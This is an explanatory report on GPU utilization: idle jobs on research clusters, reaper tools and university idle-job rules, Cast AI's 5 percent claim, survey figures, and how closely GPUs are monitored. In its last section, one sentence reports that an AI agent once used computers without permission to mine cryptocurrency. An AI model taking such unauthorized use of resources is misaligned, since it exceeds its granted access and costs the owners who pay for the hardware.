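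This works only if switching is fast. Aegaeon keeps the serving program running and replaces only the model, whose parameters it stores in the server's main memory. It also moves the KV caches of unfinished answers out of the GPU and back. These changes cut the switching time from as much as 26.9 seconds to under one second. About half of the switches were nearly instant because the next model was already in the GPU's memory.

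Aegaeon cut the number of GPUs serving 47 models in the marketplace from 1,192 to 213. Alibaba Cloud (2025) confirms that the marketplace uses Aegaeon's core technology. The 979 GPUs saved are about 3 percent of the marketplace's total. If Alibaba could make the same 82 percent reduction for all its rarely used models, it would free about 4,400 GPUs, or nearly 15 percent of the total.

The utilization figures are harder to interpret. Before Aegaeon, GPU utilization averaged 13.3 percent for the model with the lowest load and 33.9 percent for the one with the highest. With Aegaeon, it was 48.1 percent. But if 213 GPUs do the work of 1,192, utilization should rise 5.6-fold, so it should have started below 9 percent. Xiang and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. One possible reason is that the usual utilization measure isn't proportional to the work a GPU does.

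The paper's figure of up to seven models per GPU leaves out the GPUs that processed prompts. In that test, ten GPUs generated answers for 70 models and another six processed the prompts, so the average over all 16 GPUs was 4.4 models each.

How much pooling saves depends on how long users are willing to wait. Xiang and colleagues normally allowed 10 seconds for the first token and 0.1 seconds for each later token. When they tightened the limits to 2 seconds and 0.02 seconds, the GPU had little spare time between tokens, and Aegaeon no longer did better than an older system that keeps at most two models loaded on each GPU. In *Prism*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues also try to lower the cost of serving several models, by shifting GPU memory between them.

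## How long do jobs hold GPUs they do not use, and how are these reclaimed?

Some jobs hold GPUs for hours or days without running anything on them. The published figures for this loss are 2.8 percent of reserved GPU time at one university and about 5.5 percent at NVIDIA. Light use wastes far more GPU time, but idle jobs are easier to fix because an operator only has to end them, and many operators now do so automatically. Their rules work well on GPUs that show no activity, but they miss some abandoned jobs, and some rules exempt interactive sessions, where people often leave GPUs idle.

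### Jobs that never use their GPUs

Sheinberg and colleagues counted the jobs on their university cluster that never used a GPU from start to finish, and sorted them by duration.

| Duration of the idle job | Share of all jobs | Share of reserved GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 14.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 to 10 minutes | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| 10 minutes to 2 hours | 2.2% | 0.44% |
| 2 to 8 hours | 0.4% | 0.12% |
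| Over 8 hours | 0.6% | 2.15% |

The paper puts the total at 2.82 percent of reserved GPU time, slightly more than the sum of the rows. Most of these jobs lasted less than a minute. Of those 1,043 short jobs, 1,041 finished successfully, so they were probably tiny tasks that didn't need a GPU rather than programs that crashed. About three-quarters of the lost time came from the 0.6 percent of jobs that ran for more than eight hours (about 44 jobs).

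The cluster's 319 GPUs could supply 319 × 24 × 10 = 76,560 GPU-hours in the ten days of the study. If jobs had reserved every GPU the whole time, 2.15 percent of the reserved time would be 1,646 GPU-hours. The long idle jobs therefore held at most about 1,646 / 240 = 6.9 of the 319 GPUs on average. If each of these jobs had one GPU, it held that GPU for up to 37 hours.

Seven more A100s would have helped the people in the queue slightly. The cluster's average compute utilization was 29 percent, and it would have risen only to about 32 percent even if other jobs had used all the wholly idle GPU time at full capacity.

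The table leaves out jobs that were forgotten after their GPUs had done some work. For example, a job that trained a model for an hour and then sat idle for two days doesn't count as wholly idle. The time lost to such jobs could be larger than 2.8 percent.

### Why jobs keep GPUs idle

NVIDIA's engineers found five common causes of idle GPUs on the company's research clusters. Some jobs run on GPU nodes but process data only on CPUs. Some reserve a whole node and use only part of it. Some look active but have stalled, and others are waiting for software or data to download. The fifth cause is interactive sessions that users have left open.

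Gao and colleagues found similar cases when they looked for the causes of low utilization in 400 jobs at Microsoft, but these were only 34 of the 706 problems they identified.

| Problem | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive session | 15 | A session held four V100s for over four hours and used them less than 1% of the time |
| Job that continues after its work is done | 9 | A job held eight V100s for an extra ten minutes |
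| More GPUs than the program uses | 6 | Four of a job's eight GPUs stayed at zero throughout |
| No work for a GPU at all | 4 | A job analyzed data on CPUs only |

Gao and colleagues call the second problem an "unreleased job". In their example, a developer assumed that the upload of the final result to shared storage would run in the background, and made the program sleep for several extra minutes after training so that the job would not end too early. But the program already waited for the upload to finish, so the pause only kept eight GPUs from other users. In other cases, developers ended their jobs themselves and were slow to notice that the computation was over.

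Unreleased jobs account for 1.3 percent of the problems Gao and colleagues found, but their sample probably missed the worst of these jobs. It excluded jobs that were still running, had failed or had been stopped before finishing. A forgotten job is likely to fall into one of these groups because it often runs until a person or a time limit ends it.

A single interactive session can waste more GPU time. The session in the table held its GPUs for a combined 17 hours and used them for ten minutes at most, because the developer's work ran mostly on the CPUs. Gao and colleagues note that nobody can predict when such a session will need its GPUs next. They suggest moving this work to a separate service on hardware that the operator can take back.

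Alibaba's ASI cluster has the same problem on a larger scale. Li and colleagues found that development sessions are the longest tasks in the cluster and make the least use of their GPUs, CPUs and memory. The median session requests 16 CPU cores per GPU, twice as many as online inference. Free GPUs on ASI are often unusable for lack of CPUs, so an idle session can block GPUs it doesn't hold.

Development is only 3.4 percent of ASI's workload, but almost all of it runs at high priority, so the scheduler doesn't stop a session to make room for another job. Users could lend out the GPUs by marking a session "Standby", but someone who has forgotten a session won't do that. Standby also replaces the main program, which would probably erase whatever the session held in memory.

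Some jobs receive a GPU but never run a program. Zhang and Liao found this in 53 percent of ASI's execution records. They also cite research on detecting and reclaiming GPUs that Kubernetes has assigned but that do no useful work, a problem called "ghost occupancy".

Zhang and Liao try to prevent jobs from holding GPUs without ever becoming ready. They trained a model to predict whether a job will become ready, based on nine facts such as its type, duration and GPU model. Their scheduler first admits the jobs with the best predicted chance. In a simulation, this reduced the share of the cluster's GPUs held by jobs that never became ready from 44 to 27 percent. These percentages describe simulated admissions, not GPU time that Alibaba actually lost. The method may also only postpone the problem, since the doubtful jobs will take up GPUs later if their owners still want to run them.

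### How NVIDIA reclaims idle GPUs

Schedulers do not normally take a GPU away from a job for leaving it idle. CNCF's *The problem nobody talks about* (2026), an article from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, explains that the Kubernetes scheduler tracks which GPUs a job has but not how much the job uses them. The scheduler can stop one job to make room for another, but it compares only their priorities, so an idle job keeps its GPUs if the waiting job has the same priority. To get them back, an operator needs a separate program that measures GPU activity and ends idle jobs.

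NVIDIA's engineers built such a program, an idle-job reaper. They first had to combine DCGM's readings of each GPU's activity with Slurm's records of which job held it. Slurm supplied data only every five minutes, but that was enough to detect an hour of inactivity. The reaper works in four steps:

1. It monitors the utilization of each job's GPUs.
2. It flags a job if the GPUs have been inactive for too long.
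3. It ends the job, which makes the GPUs available to others.
4. It records how much capacity it recovered and which settings the user had chosen.

Users can adjust the threshold for their own jobs. If a program regularly spends two hours preparing data on CPUs, its owner can make the reaper wait longer. A cautious user could also set a needlessly long threshold, but the engineers can see this in the reaper's log.

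The reaper can miss stalled jobs because it uses the coarse utilization number, which can stay high when a program is stuck, for example if its GPUs are endlessly waiting for each other. NVIDIA plans to switch to a more precise measure of activity, though this won't necessarily reveal every stuck program.

The engineers also wrote a tool to find jobs that reserve a whole node but use only some of its GPUs. An internal website showed researchers how much GPU time their jobs were wasting, and the engineers worked directly with the teams that wasted the most.

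Together, these measures reduced idle waste from roughly 5.5 percent to about 1 percent, which shows that an operator can eliminate most hour-long idleness. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, that reduction would free about 45. NVIDIA doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the reaper, and its engineers believe that making the waste visible was enough to change some people's behavior. NVIDIA also doesn't report how often the reaper ended a job that its owner still needed.

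### Idle rules at universities

Several universities have published rules for ending idle jobs. Princeton University's *Automatically Cancel GPU Jobs at 0% Utilization* documents a tool that other institutions can install and adjust. UVA Research Computing's *User Notification and Enforcement* describes the policy at the University of Virginia, which began ending idle jobs in September 2025. UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance* gives the University of Florida's rule, and Northeastern Research Computing's *IdleBot* gives Northeastern University's.

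| Operator | When the system ends a job | Warnings | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University (example settings) | No GPU activity after 2 hours | Emails after 60 and 105 minutes | Short one-GPU interactive sessions; listed users |
| UVA Research Computing | No activity in the first 3 hours, or for 5 hours in a row later | Two emails | Interactive and dedicated GPUs; paid computing time; approved users |
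| UFIT Research Computing | No activity for 1 hour | None mentioned | L4 GPUs, for now |
| Northeastern Research Computing | Low use for 1 hour | Email after 15 minutes | GPUs outside the public nodes |

Princeton's tool seems to catch only jobs that have never used a GPU. It counts a GPU as idle if every reading, usually taken every 30 seconds, is zero. It can keep a list of jobs that have used their GPUs so that it doesn't need to check them again. A session that trained a model for five minutes on Monday could then sit idle all week without being caught. Virginia's second rule covers this case by ending a job after five hours without activity at any point.

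Virginia's exception for interactive sessions may exempt a lot of idle time. On MIT's SuperCloud, for example, such sessions took 18 percent of the GPU-hours. Leniency is reasonable because ending a session can destroy unsaved work. Florida makes no such exception and advises interactive users to cancel their session when they stop working and request a new one when they return.

That advice is hard to follow when GPUs are scarce. On Sheinberg and colleagues' cluster, the median one-GPU job waited almost two hours in the queue, so a researcher who gave up a GPU might wait that long for another. Keeping an idle GPU can therefore make sense for the researcher, even though it makes the queue longer for everyone else.

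Some users at Florida have run fake workloads to keep their GPUs from looking idle. This is easy with the coarse utilization number, since even a tiny program can push it to 100 percent. Such a program would show very low SM activity, but so do some genuine research jobs. Florida suspends offenders' accounts for two weeks and requires their sponsors to acknowledge the violation. The university reports that its idle rule has shortened queues, but gives no figures.

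Florida recommends splitting jobs that alternate between GPU and CPU work into a chain of smaller jobs, each starting when the previous one ends. This frees the GPU during the CPU stages, but each GPU stage may have to queue for a GPU again.

The universities also differ in how they handle jobs with only some GPUs idle. Florida ends the whole job if any GPU is idle. Princeton's tool does the same by default, but operators can set it to allow, for example, one idle GPU out of eight. Virginia Tech ARC's *Your Responsibilities For Running Jobs on Compute Nodes* asks users to check each GPU and cancel a job if one of its five GPUs is idle. Cancelling such a job frees all five GPUs but interrupts the work on four of them.

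A milder approach is to send reports while letting the jobs run. Princeton's software can produce a weekly list of the users with the most GPU-hours at zero utilization and email each of them. Harvard uses the same software to send weekly emails about inefficient jobs, according to Harvard FASRC's *Job Defense Shield*. An email sent afterward doesn't free the idle GPU, but it may stop the user from repeating the mistake.

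### How long should an operator wait?

Sheinberg and colleagues' data suggest that a rule that waits longer before reclaiming idle GPUs can recover nearly as much GPU time as one that reclaims them sooner. If each of the 44 long idle jobs held one GPU for 37 hours, together they held 1,628 GPU-hours.

| The system ends an idle job after | GPU time recovered from the 44 jobs |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% |
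| 2 hours | 95% |
| 5 hours | 86% |

Reclaiming GPUs only after they have been idle for five hours can still recover much of the lost time, because most of the loss comes from a few very long jobs. The longer wait also gives healthy jobs more time to finish downloading data or preparing it on CPUs. But a five-hour rule would recover almost nothing in a cluster where most idle periods last two or three hours.

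Princeton's research computing group helped Sheinberg and colleagues install their monitoring software, so its canceling tool might have been available for the cluster they studied, though their paper doesn't discuss it. If the tool was running there in fall 2024 with a two-hour limit, the 44 jobs must have been exempt. Otherwise, running it could have recovered most of the time those jobs wasted.

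### Notebooks and services on Kubernetes

Many people use GPUs through notebooks, web pages where they write and run code a few lines at a time. Notebook services often close inactive sessions automatically, but they typically check the user's activity rather than the GPU's. Red Hat's *Stop wasting GPU allocation in Kubernetes with GPU pruner* (2026) explains that the software company's AI platform looks for active browser sessions and requests. A notebook that passes this check can keep holding an idle GPU.

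GPU-pruner, an open-source tool that Red Hat describes, flags a program by default if its GPU activity has stayed below 1 percent for 35 minutes. It ignores programs that started less than 35 minutes ago, because they may still be loading. After flagging a program, the tool can message the owner on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the owner has a set time to ask for an extension.

If nobody answers, GPU-pruner finds the setting that tells Kubernetes how many copies of the program to run and changes it to zero. Stopping the program alone wouldn't free the GPU for long, because Kubernetes automatically replaces many programs that disappear. The configuration stays in place, so the owner can start the program again later, but anything stored only in memory is lost.

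GPU-pruner can also scale down inference services, which most university rules don't need to cover. Suppose a team's chatbot gets its last request of the day at 8 p.m. GPU-pruner would flag it at 8:35 and release its GPU if the owner didn't reply. The GPU could then run other jobs overnight, but a person or an automated process would have to restart the chatbot before it could answer its first user in the morning.

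Even so, a 35-minute limit would recover little of the idle time between requests. Lei and colleagues found that only one in a hundred pauses with a program loaded lasted longer than about 14 minutes. A service that gets one request every half hour would never reach the limit, even though its GPU would be idle almost all the time.

Shorter limits are more likely to end jobs that are still starting up. AMD's Resource Manager can end programs that fall below a chosen level of activity, and AMD's setup example sets the threshold at 10 percent for 15 minutes. One job in Gao and colleagues' study needed about 16 minutes just to copy its software from shared storage. Unless the timer allowed for startup, that rule would have ended the job before its real work began.

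Red Hat acknowledges that GPU-pruner can make the same mistake with programs that take longer than 35 minutes to start. It also misses programs if an operator has misconfigured the monitoring system to label GPU readings with the name of the monitoring program instead of the user's program. As of August 2026, Red Hat's team had not put the tool into production on its own cluster, so there are no results to compare with NVIDIA's.

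### Time limits

Most research clusters also limit how long a job can run, whether or not it is using its GPUs. The user requests a run time, up to a maximum set by the operator, and the scheduler ends the job when that time is up. University at Albany's *DGX Cloud* allows up to two GPUs for seven days, so a forgotten job there can waste at most 2 × 7 × 24 = 336 GPU-hours. Meta's research clusters have the same seven-day maximum, while SuperCloud ended interactive sessions after 12 or 24 hours.

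A job's time limit is often far longer than the job needs, because users are bad at estimating how long their jobs will take. In Sheinberg and colleagues' data, only about a fifth of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual running time, and many were off by a factor of ten or more. Users also have a reason to request too much time, since a job that reaches its limit may lose unsaved work. If a program that needs five hours gets stuck after two, a 50-hour limit lets it hold its GPU for another 48.

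About 34 percent of the jobs on that cluster ended because they reached their time limit. Many users had probably underestimated the running time, and some jobs save their progress regularly and run until the limit on purpose, so these jobs had not necessarily been forgotten.

Strict limits also cause problems. NVIDIA's users got around them by submitting long chains of jobs, each of which continued the work of the one before. Many of these jobs stayed in the queue after nobody needed them, and a chain could run a faulty program over and over. NVIDIA's engineers wrote another tool that detects and cancels such chains.

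An inference service often has no time limit, because users expect it to be available whenever they need it. If it crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts it. The service can keep running for months after a team stops using the model, unless someone checks how many requests it gets. Florida avoids this by banning interactive language model servers from its research cluster and referring their owners to a separate service.

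Machines that belong to one person for a long period have the same weakness. Li and colleagues at RMIT University compare their shared system with giving every research student a separate virtual machine. Students use such machines heavily during experiments and hardly at all in between. Because no scheduler would reclaim the idle machines, Li and colleagues estimate that average GPU utilization would be below 30 percent, though they did not measure it.

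A rented cloud machine normally runs, and costs money, until the customer shuts it down. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a tool that looks for idle machines, but it is much slower than a university's reaper. According to *GPU cost optimization is not rightsizing*, a blog post from PointFive, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, the tool classifies a GPU machine as idle only if it meets five conditions over 14 days, including that the GPU was inactive more than 99 percent of the time. A machine with eight GPUs would accumulate 2,688 GPU-hours in those two weeks. About three and a half hours of use could keep it from being classified as idle. The tool only recommends a change, which the customer has to make.

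### After the owner has left

No published cluster trace reports how long jobs hold GPUs after their owners have left or lost interest, because traces record when a GPU became free but not when the owner stopped needing the job.

The time of a job's last GPU activity is a poor guide to when its owner stopped needing the GPU. The owner may have given up on the experiment days before the program finished, or may be asleep and planning to continue in the morning. Logins would be better evidence, but people also log out of jobs they still want.

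Operators could collect some of the missing data by counting how many users cancel an idle job after a warning email, how many start using the GPU again and how many never respond. The jobs whose owners never respond would probably include most of the forgotten ones, along with some whose owners were just away. The universities' published rules don't include these counts.

The idle rules limit how long an unused GPU can be held. If the owner of a job at Florida leaves and the GPU goes idle, the system should end the job after about an hour. At Virginia, this takes five hours or slightly longer, unless the job is exempt. If the program keeps computing, no idle rule applies, and it can hold its GPUs until it finishes or reaches its time limit. An abandoned inference service or rented machine may have no limit and can keep running as long as someone pays for it.

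## Are companies' cloud GPUs really 95 percent idle?

Companies' cloud GPUs as a group are probably not 95 percent idle, though some companies' GPUs may well be. The claim comes from Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs. It measured an average GPU utilization of 5 percent in clusters that did not yet use its product. Researchers have found similar figures for GPUs that serve models with few users. A survey of companies suggests that typical use is low, but several times higher than 5 percent.

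### What Cast AI measured

Cast AI's *kubernetes optimization report* (2026) covers tens of thousands of Kubernetes clusters that companies run in the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) gives the number as 23,000. The GPU readings run until April 2026. Average use of other hardware was also low, at 8 percent for CPUs and 20 percent for memory.

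Cast AI took all its readings before the companies switched on its automation. A company that already kept its GPUs busy would have little reason to hire Cast AI, so the sample probably contains more waste than average. Cast AI also benefits from reporting low GPU use, which is a reason to look closely at the method, though it doesn't make the readings wrong.

The method section doesn't give the number of clusters with GPUs. Many Kubernetes clusters run only ordinary web software, so the GPU average may cover far fewer than 23,000 clusters. The section also doesn't specify whether a cluster with two GPUs counts as much as one with 200, which can change the result greatly. Suppose 90 small clusters have four GPUs each, in use 2 percent of the time, and ten large clusters have 100 GPUs each, in use 32 percent of the time. Average use is 5 percent if every cluster counts equally and about 24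 percent if every GPU does.

| How the analyst averages | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every cluster counts equally | (90 × 2% + 10 × 32%) ÷ 100 | 5% |
| Every GPU counts equally | (360 × 2% + 1,000 × 32%) ÷ 1,360 | 24% |

Cast AI writes that companies have about 20 times as much GPU capacity as their programs use. The 5 percent figure implies this only if every GPU counts equally. In the example, companies would have about four times as much as they use. An earlier Cast AI report, based on 2023 data, suggests that cluster size matters in practice. CPU utilization was 13 percent in clusters with at least 50 CPUs and 17 percent in those with at least 1,000.

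The meaning of the 5 percent also depends on the measure. If it is device-reported utilization, the average GPU had no program running 95 percent of the time, but if it is SM activity, a program could have been running all day on a twentieth of the chip. In the Cast AI (2026) press release, company president Laurent Gil says "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing", which fits device-reported utilization better than SM activity.

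Elsewhere the same report uses "utilization" in another sense. In one cluster, sharing GPUs between programs raised utilization from around 100 percent to between 200 and 300 percent. A GPU can't be active more than 100 percent of the time, so this figure is probably the number of GPUs that programs requested divided by the number that existed. By this measure, utilization is 250 percent when programs request 100 GPUs and share 40, even if those 40 are idle.

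The report concludes that GPU utilization fell, along with CPU and memory utilization. But Gil (2026) explains in *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* that this was the first year the company included GPUs, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

The press broadened the claim. Sherman (2026), in *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, applied the average for Cast AI's sample to enterprise GPUs in general. The headline of TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* refers to "millions of GPUs". Cast AI mentions millions of "compute resources", but this count includes CPUs, memory, network and storage.

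### The clusters that did better

One organization in Cast AI's data reached 49 percent utilization on a single cluster of 136 H200s and 30 percent on its H100s. Gil attributes the tenfold gap between the H200 cluster and the average almost entirely to technique.

The claim that companies' cloud GPUs are 95 percent idle is hard to accept without knowing what the GPUs were being used for. A cluster training a model, as the Shanghai clusters were, would show far higher utilization than one running a chatbot that gets a few questions an hour, even if both companies managed their GPUs equally well.

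Cast AI has better evidence that technique matters from ALLEN Digital, an online education company, because the models were the same before and after the changes. The company ran seven models on GPUs that it paid for around the clock, although requests came only occasionally. Letting models take turns on a GPU cut costs by 20 percent, and putting more models on the same machines raised the savings to between 30 and 40 percent. Total cost savings passed 70 percent after the company also moved to machines with less CPU capacity and memory. That figure doesn't measure how much busier the GPUs became, though, because half of the machines were a cheaper type that the cloud provider can take back.

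### What companies say about their own GPUs

The technology news site VentureBeat surveys people at organizations with at least 100 employees about their AI infrastructure. According to *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, 385 people took part in the three rounds from July to September 2026, and 79 percent reported that their GPUs were idle at least half the time. The monthly figures ranged from 77 to 81 percent.

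VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) gives 81 percent for September, but only for organizations that run AI in production. The 79 percent figure may therefore also be based on fewer than 385 people.

The Chinese article uses "idle at least half the time" and "average utilization of no more than 50 percent" interchangeably. A GPU that computes continuously on 40 percent of its units fits the second description but not the first. VentureBeat's *The AI compute gap*, which covers an earlier survey round in June, describes the question behind the figures. Respondents chose from a list the share of GPU capacity that their organizations actually use.

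| Answer in June 2026 | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 15% |
| 10 to 25% | 34% |
| 26 to 50% | 37% |
| Over 50% | 12% |
| Don't measure it | 8% |
| Use models through an API and run no GPUs | 7% |

If the later rounds kept this question, "idle at least half the time" is VentureBeat's paraphrase, because the question as described doesn't mention time. Someone whose company has assigned 40 of its 100 GPUs to jobs could reasonably answer 40 percent, and so could someone who had seen 40 percent utilization in nvidia-smi.

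Even the June result exists in two versions, because fourteen people chose more than one range. Counting each person once gives 83 out of 100 organizations with GPUs at or below 50 percent utilization. VentureBeat's *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* gives 86 percent, the sum of the first three rows, which counts some people twice.

Many of the answers were probably guesses. VentureBeat counts 100 of the 107 organizations as operating GPUs, but only 6 percent ran their own GPU clusters. Most used large clouds or models from companies such as Google and OpenAI. Customers can measure the activity of a GPU they rent, but they cannot see how busy Google's chips are when they send questions to Gemini. Moreover, 38 percent of the organizations were still experimenting with AI and had nothing in production. The participants also selected themselves, and VentureBeat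 advises readers to treat the June results as a rough indication.

People often cite the survey alongside Cast AI's figure, but the two don't match well. Taking the middle of each range in the table gives an average utilization of about 30 percent, six times Cast AI's 5 percent. If 5 percent were typical, most respondents should have chosen "under 10 percent", but only 15 percent did. Either the respondents overestimate how busy their GPUs are, or Cast AI's clusters are unusually idle, or both.

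### Why a company would keep a GPU it isn't using

Gil's main explanation is hoarding. New GPUs take a long time to arrive, and a company that gives one up may not get it back. In January 2026, Amazon raised the price of reserving H200s by 15 percent. A company that had locked in the old price would have to pay more if it gave up its GPUs and later reserved them again.

Keeping an unused GPU makes financial sense if

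rent while idle < chance of not getting the GPU back × cost of being without it

For example, a company might rent a machine with eight GPUs for $40 an hour and not need it for 60 hours over a weekend. Keeping it costs $2,400. If being without it on Monday would delay a product and cost $50,000, the company should keep the machine if the chance of not getting it back in time is above 4.8 percent.

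Gil argues that hoarding GPUs is no longer worth the money at 5 percent utilization, but that depends on how much a delay would cost. If the same company uses the machine for one eight-hour day a week, it pays about $6,400 a week for idle hours. Keeping the machine is still cheaper if the chance of not getting it back is above 13 percent. Each company that keeps its GPUs leaves fewer for the others, which raises everyone's chance of not getting one back, so more companies hold on to theirs. Gil calls this a scarcity loop.

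Cast AI's data on spot instances fit this account. Spot instances are spare machines that a cloud provider rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice. They made up only about 2 percent of the GPUs in the sample, partly because providers had none to offer for most GPU types. If providers had few spare GPUs, the idle ones must have been mostly in customers' hands. Some spot GPUs were also likely to be taken back within a day. A customer who rented a T4, an old and fairly weak GPU, had a less than 20 percent chance of keeping it for a full day in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, compared with more than 90 percent in its Paris region.

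Cast AI didn't measure how many GPUs companies kept out of fear, so hoarding is Gil's interpretation. The report also found that GPU use varied widely within a day and between weekdays and weekends, which suggests that many companies buy enough for their busiest hours. Daily peaks alone are unlikely to explain an average of 5 percent, because demand would have to peak at 20 times its average to fill all the GPUs. A more ordinary cause is that companies give each model its own GPU. This left thousands of GPUs in Alibaba Cloud's marketplace with little work, even without hoarding.

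Others in the industry also blame fear. Debo Ray, the founder of the cloud infrastructure company DevZero, told TechNewsWorld that a single missed GPU reservation can make leaders "panic-buy capacity", and that nobody reconsiders the decision once the crisis is over. He cited clusters with 96 GPUs running at 23 percent utilization, equivalent to about 22 fully used GPUs. In December 2026, Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps was still describing a similar problem, with a shortage that had spread to CPUs and memory while capacity that customers had paid for sat idle (Stevens, 2026, *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*). ScaleOps, like Cast AI, sells software that reduces such waste.

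The Chinese article adds a reason that has little to do with how well companies manage their GPUs. Many companies bought or reserved GPUs during the shortage, but their engineers then preferred the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which customers pay to use over the internet and can't run on their own GPUs. This would also explain why 70 percent of the survey's organizations with low GPU use planned to add, expand or replace an AI platform within a year. Of those planning a purchase, 90 percent were considering public clouds or model providers, and only 8 percent clusters of their own. The article also points out that some of the idle GPUs may be a deliberate reserve.

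### The team that requests and the team that pays

Inside a company, the people who decide how much hardware a program gets often don't see what that hardware costs. Cast AI, writing mainly about CPUs and memory, describes how this leads to waste. An engineer requests more than the program needs, so that it won't slow down or crash. The request goes into a template that other teams copy. A program called an autoscaler then rents enough machines to cover all the requests, regardless of how much of the hardware the programs use.

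The same thing can happen with GPUs. If a template specifies ten copies of a model with one GPU each, the autoscaler will rent ten GPUs even if two could handle all the requests. The engineer who wrote the template risks complaints if the service is slow, but may never see the bill for the eight extra GPUs.

Cast AI is inconsistent about who can't see the cost. Its report says "the team responsible", while Gil's article says the team that runs the platform. Either way, nobody who sees the waste has both the authority and a reason to reduce it.

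Charging departments for the GPUs they request may not be enough to keep those GPUs busy. Alibaba's ASI cluster does this, yet the departments' online services use their GPUs very lightly. The engineers who set the requests may have little to do with their department's budget, and the department may think spare GPUs are worth the price.

### How the figures compare with measured clusters

Cast AI's 5 percent is close to the 6 percent for online inference on ASI and the 4 percent median on Alibaba's older PAI cluster, and far above the 0.11 percent that Vadari measured on 14 H100s. It is well below most figures for training and research, such as 52 percent on Philly or 29 percent at the university that Sheinberg and colleagues studied. The figure is believable if the GPUs in Cast AI's sample mostly serve models with irregular traffic, but it would be a poor estimate for an AI company that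 trains models on thousands of GPUs.

Part of the gap may also come from which GPUs the analysts counted. Most of the job studies leave out GPUs that no job held, while Cast AI writes about all the capacity companies had provisioned. If jobs held a third of a company's GPUs and used them 15 percent of the time, a trace of its jobs would show 15 percent utilization, while an average over all its GPUs would show 5 percent.

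An independent study would need to choose companies at random, including those that have never sought help with cloud costs. A cloud provider could draw this sample from its customers and take readings with their permission. The study should publish the number and type of GPUs in each cluster, and give the average both per cluster and per GPU. It should report device-reported utilization and SM activity separately, so readers can distinguish idle GPUs from lightly used ones.

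The researchers would also have to connect the readings to individual jobs, as NVIDIA did on its own research clusters. They could then ask the owners of idle GPUs whether they were keeping them for peak demand, feared they couldn't get them back after releasing them, or had forgotten them. A company could safely give up only the forgotten GPUs, but neither Cast AI's average nor VentureBeat's survey can distinguish them from the others.

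## Are GPUs watched more closely than ordinary servers?

Organizations probably watch GPUs more closely than ordinary servers, at least in large shared clusters, because GPUs cost far more and other people are often waiting to use them. But most of the evidence is indirect, and there appears to be no published survey of how closely operators watch each kind of hardware. In several documented cases, people, and once an AI agent, used computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency. As far as the public accounts show, none of these cases was discovered through a GPU utilization reading.

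### Four steps

Watching a machine can mean checking for faulty hardware, as Meta's automatic health checks do, reviewing its bills, as a finance department does, or looking for intruders, as a security team does. The claim that GPUs are watched more closely is easier to test if it is about how soon someone notices a problem. If it is true, then when a GPU and an ordinary server in the same organization both stop doing useful work, or both start running a program that nobody approved, someone who can intervene will usually find out about the GPU first.

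A fair comparison has to use GPUs and ordinary servers from the same organization. Comparing an AI company's GPUs with a forgotten web server at a small firm would mostly show how the two organizations differ.

Four things have to happen before anyone intervenes:

1. A system records what the hardware is doing.
2. A person or an alert picks up the reading.
3. Someone finds out whose work it is.
4. Someone with the authority to do so stops the work.

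If p₁ to p₄ are the chances that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have, then

Chance that someone stops the work = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

A hypothetical operator might record activity on 95 percent of its GPUs, notice 40 percent of the recorded problems, trace 90 percent of those to an owner and act on half of the ones it traces. It would then stop 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 17 percent, of all problems. Recording activity on every GPU would raise this only to 18 percent, while noticing twice as many of the recorded problems would raise it to 34 percent.

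Clusters fall short at different points in finding and fixing idle GPUs. The University of Chicago's public dashboard is based on scheduler records, which don't show whether a GPU is busy. NVIDIA had GPU activity readings for its research clusters, but its engineers had to combine them with scheduler records to tell whose job was idle. Harvard emails the owners of inefficient jobs and leaves it to them to make changes.

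### Price

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report from the security company Oligo, gives the price of renting an A100 in the cloud as $3 to $4 an hour, or about $2,200 to $2,900 for a 730-hour month. A small cloud server with two virtual CPUs has typically cost less than $100 a month. Even at $100, one A100 costs as much as 22 to 29 small servers.

An idle GPU justifies more investigation than an idle small server, and many small servers are not worth tracking down. Suppose an engineer needs two hours, at a cost of $200, to find an unused machine's owner and confirm that nobody needs it. Shutting down a server that costs $100 a month recovers that money in two months, while shutting down an A100 recovers it in two to three days.

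GPUs are also easier to keep track of because the same money buys fewer of them. A budget of $100,000 a month pays for about 34 to 46 A100s or at least 1,000 small servers. One person can know what 40 GPUs are for, but hardly anyone could know what 1,000 servers are for. The total waste may still be the same. If 30 percent of either fleet is unused, the company loses $30,000 a month.

The comparison depends on the type of server. A CPU server with a hundred or more cores can cost as much per hour as an A100, so its owner has about as much reason to watch it. The price argument applies to any expensive machine, and GPUs are among the most expensive that companies own in large numbers.

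### Queues, quotas and bills

GPUs are expensive, so their owners have a reason to check on them, and so do people waiting in a queue to use them. At the university that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, the median job that needed several GPUs waited about two days. Someone who has waited that long may well look up who is using the GPUs. This is easy in Slurm, where a standard command lists the running jobs and their owners, unless an administrator has hidden other people's jobs. People rarely wait to use another team's ordinary server, such as a web server, so they have less reason to check on it.

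In Slurm's list, these rivals can see that a colleague has held eight GPUs for five days, but normally not whether the colleague's program is using them. A queue therefore helps people find a GPU's owner more than it helps them notice that the GPU is idle. Many clusters also have short queues. The median job on Alibaba's ASI cluster waits one second, so most of its users have little reason to look at what others are doing.

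Quotas put pressure on each team to check its own jobs. If a team's jobs already hold all 16 GPUs in its quota, it has to end a job before it can start another, and an idle session is the obvious choice. The pressure disappears when the team has room left in its quota. Even then, the quota system records which team is responsible for each GPU, which isn't always clear for an old server that several teams have used.

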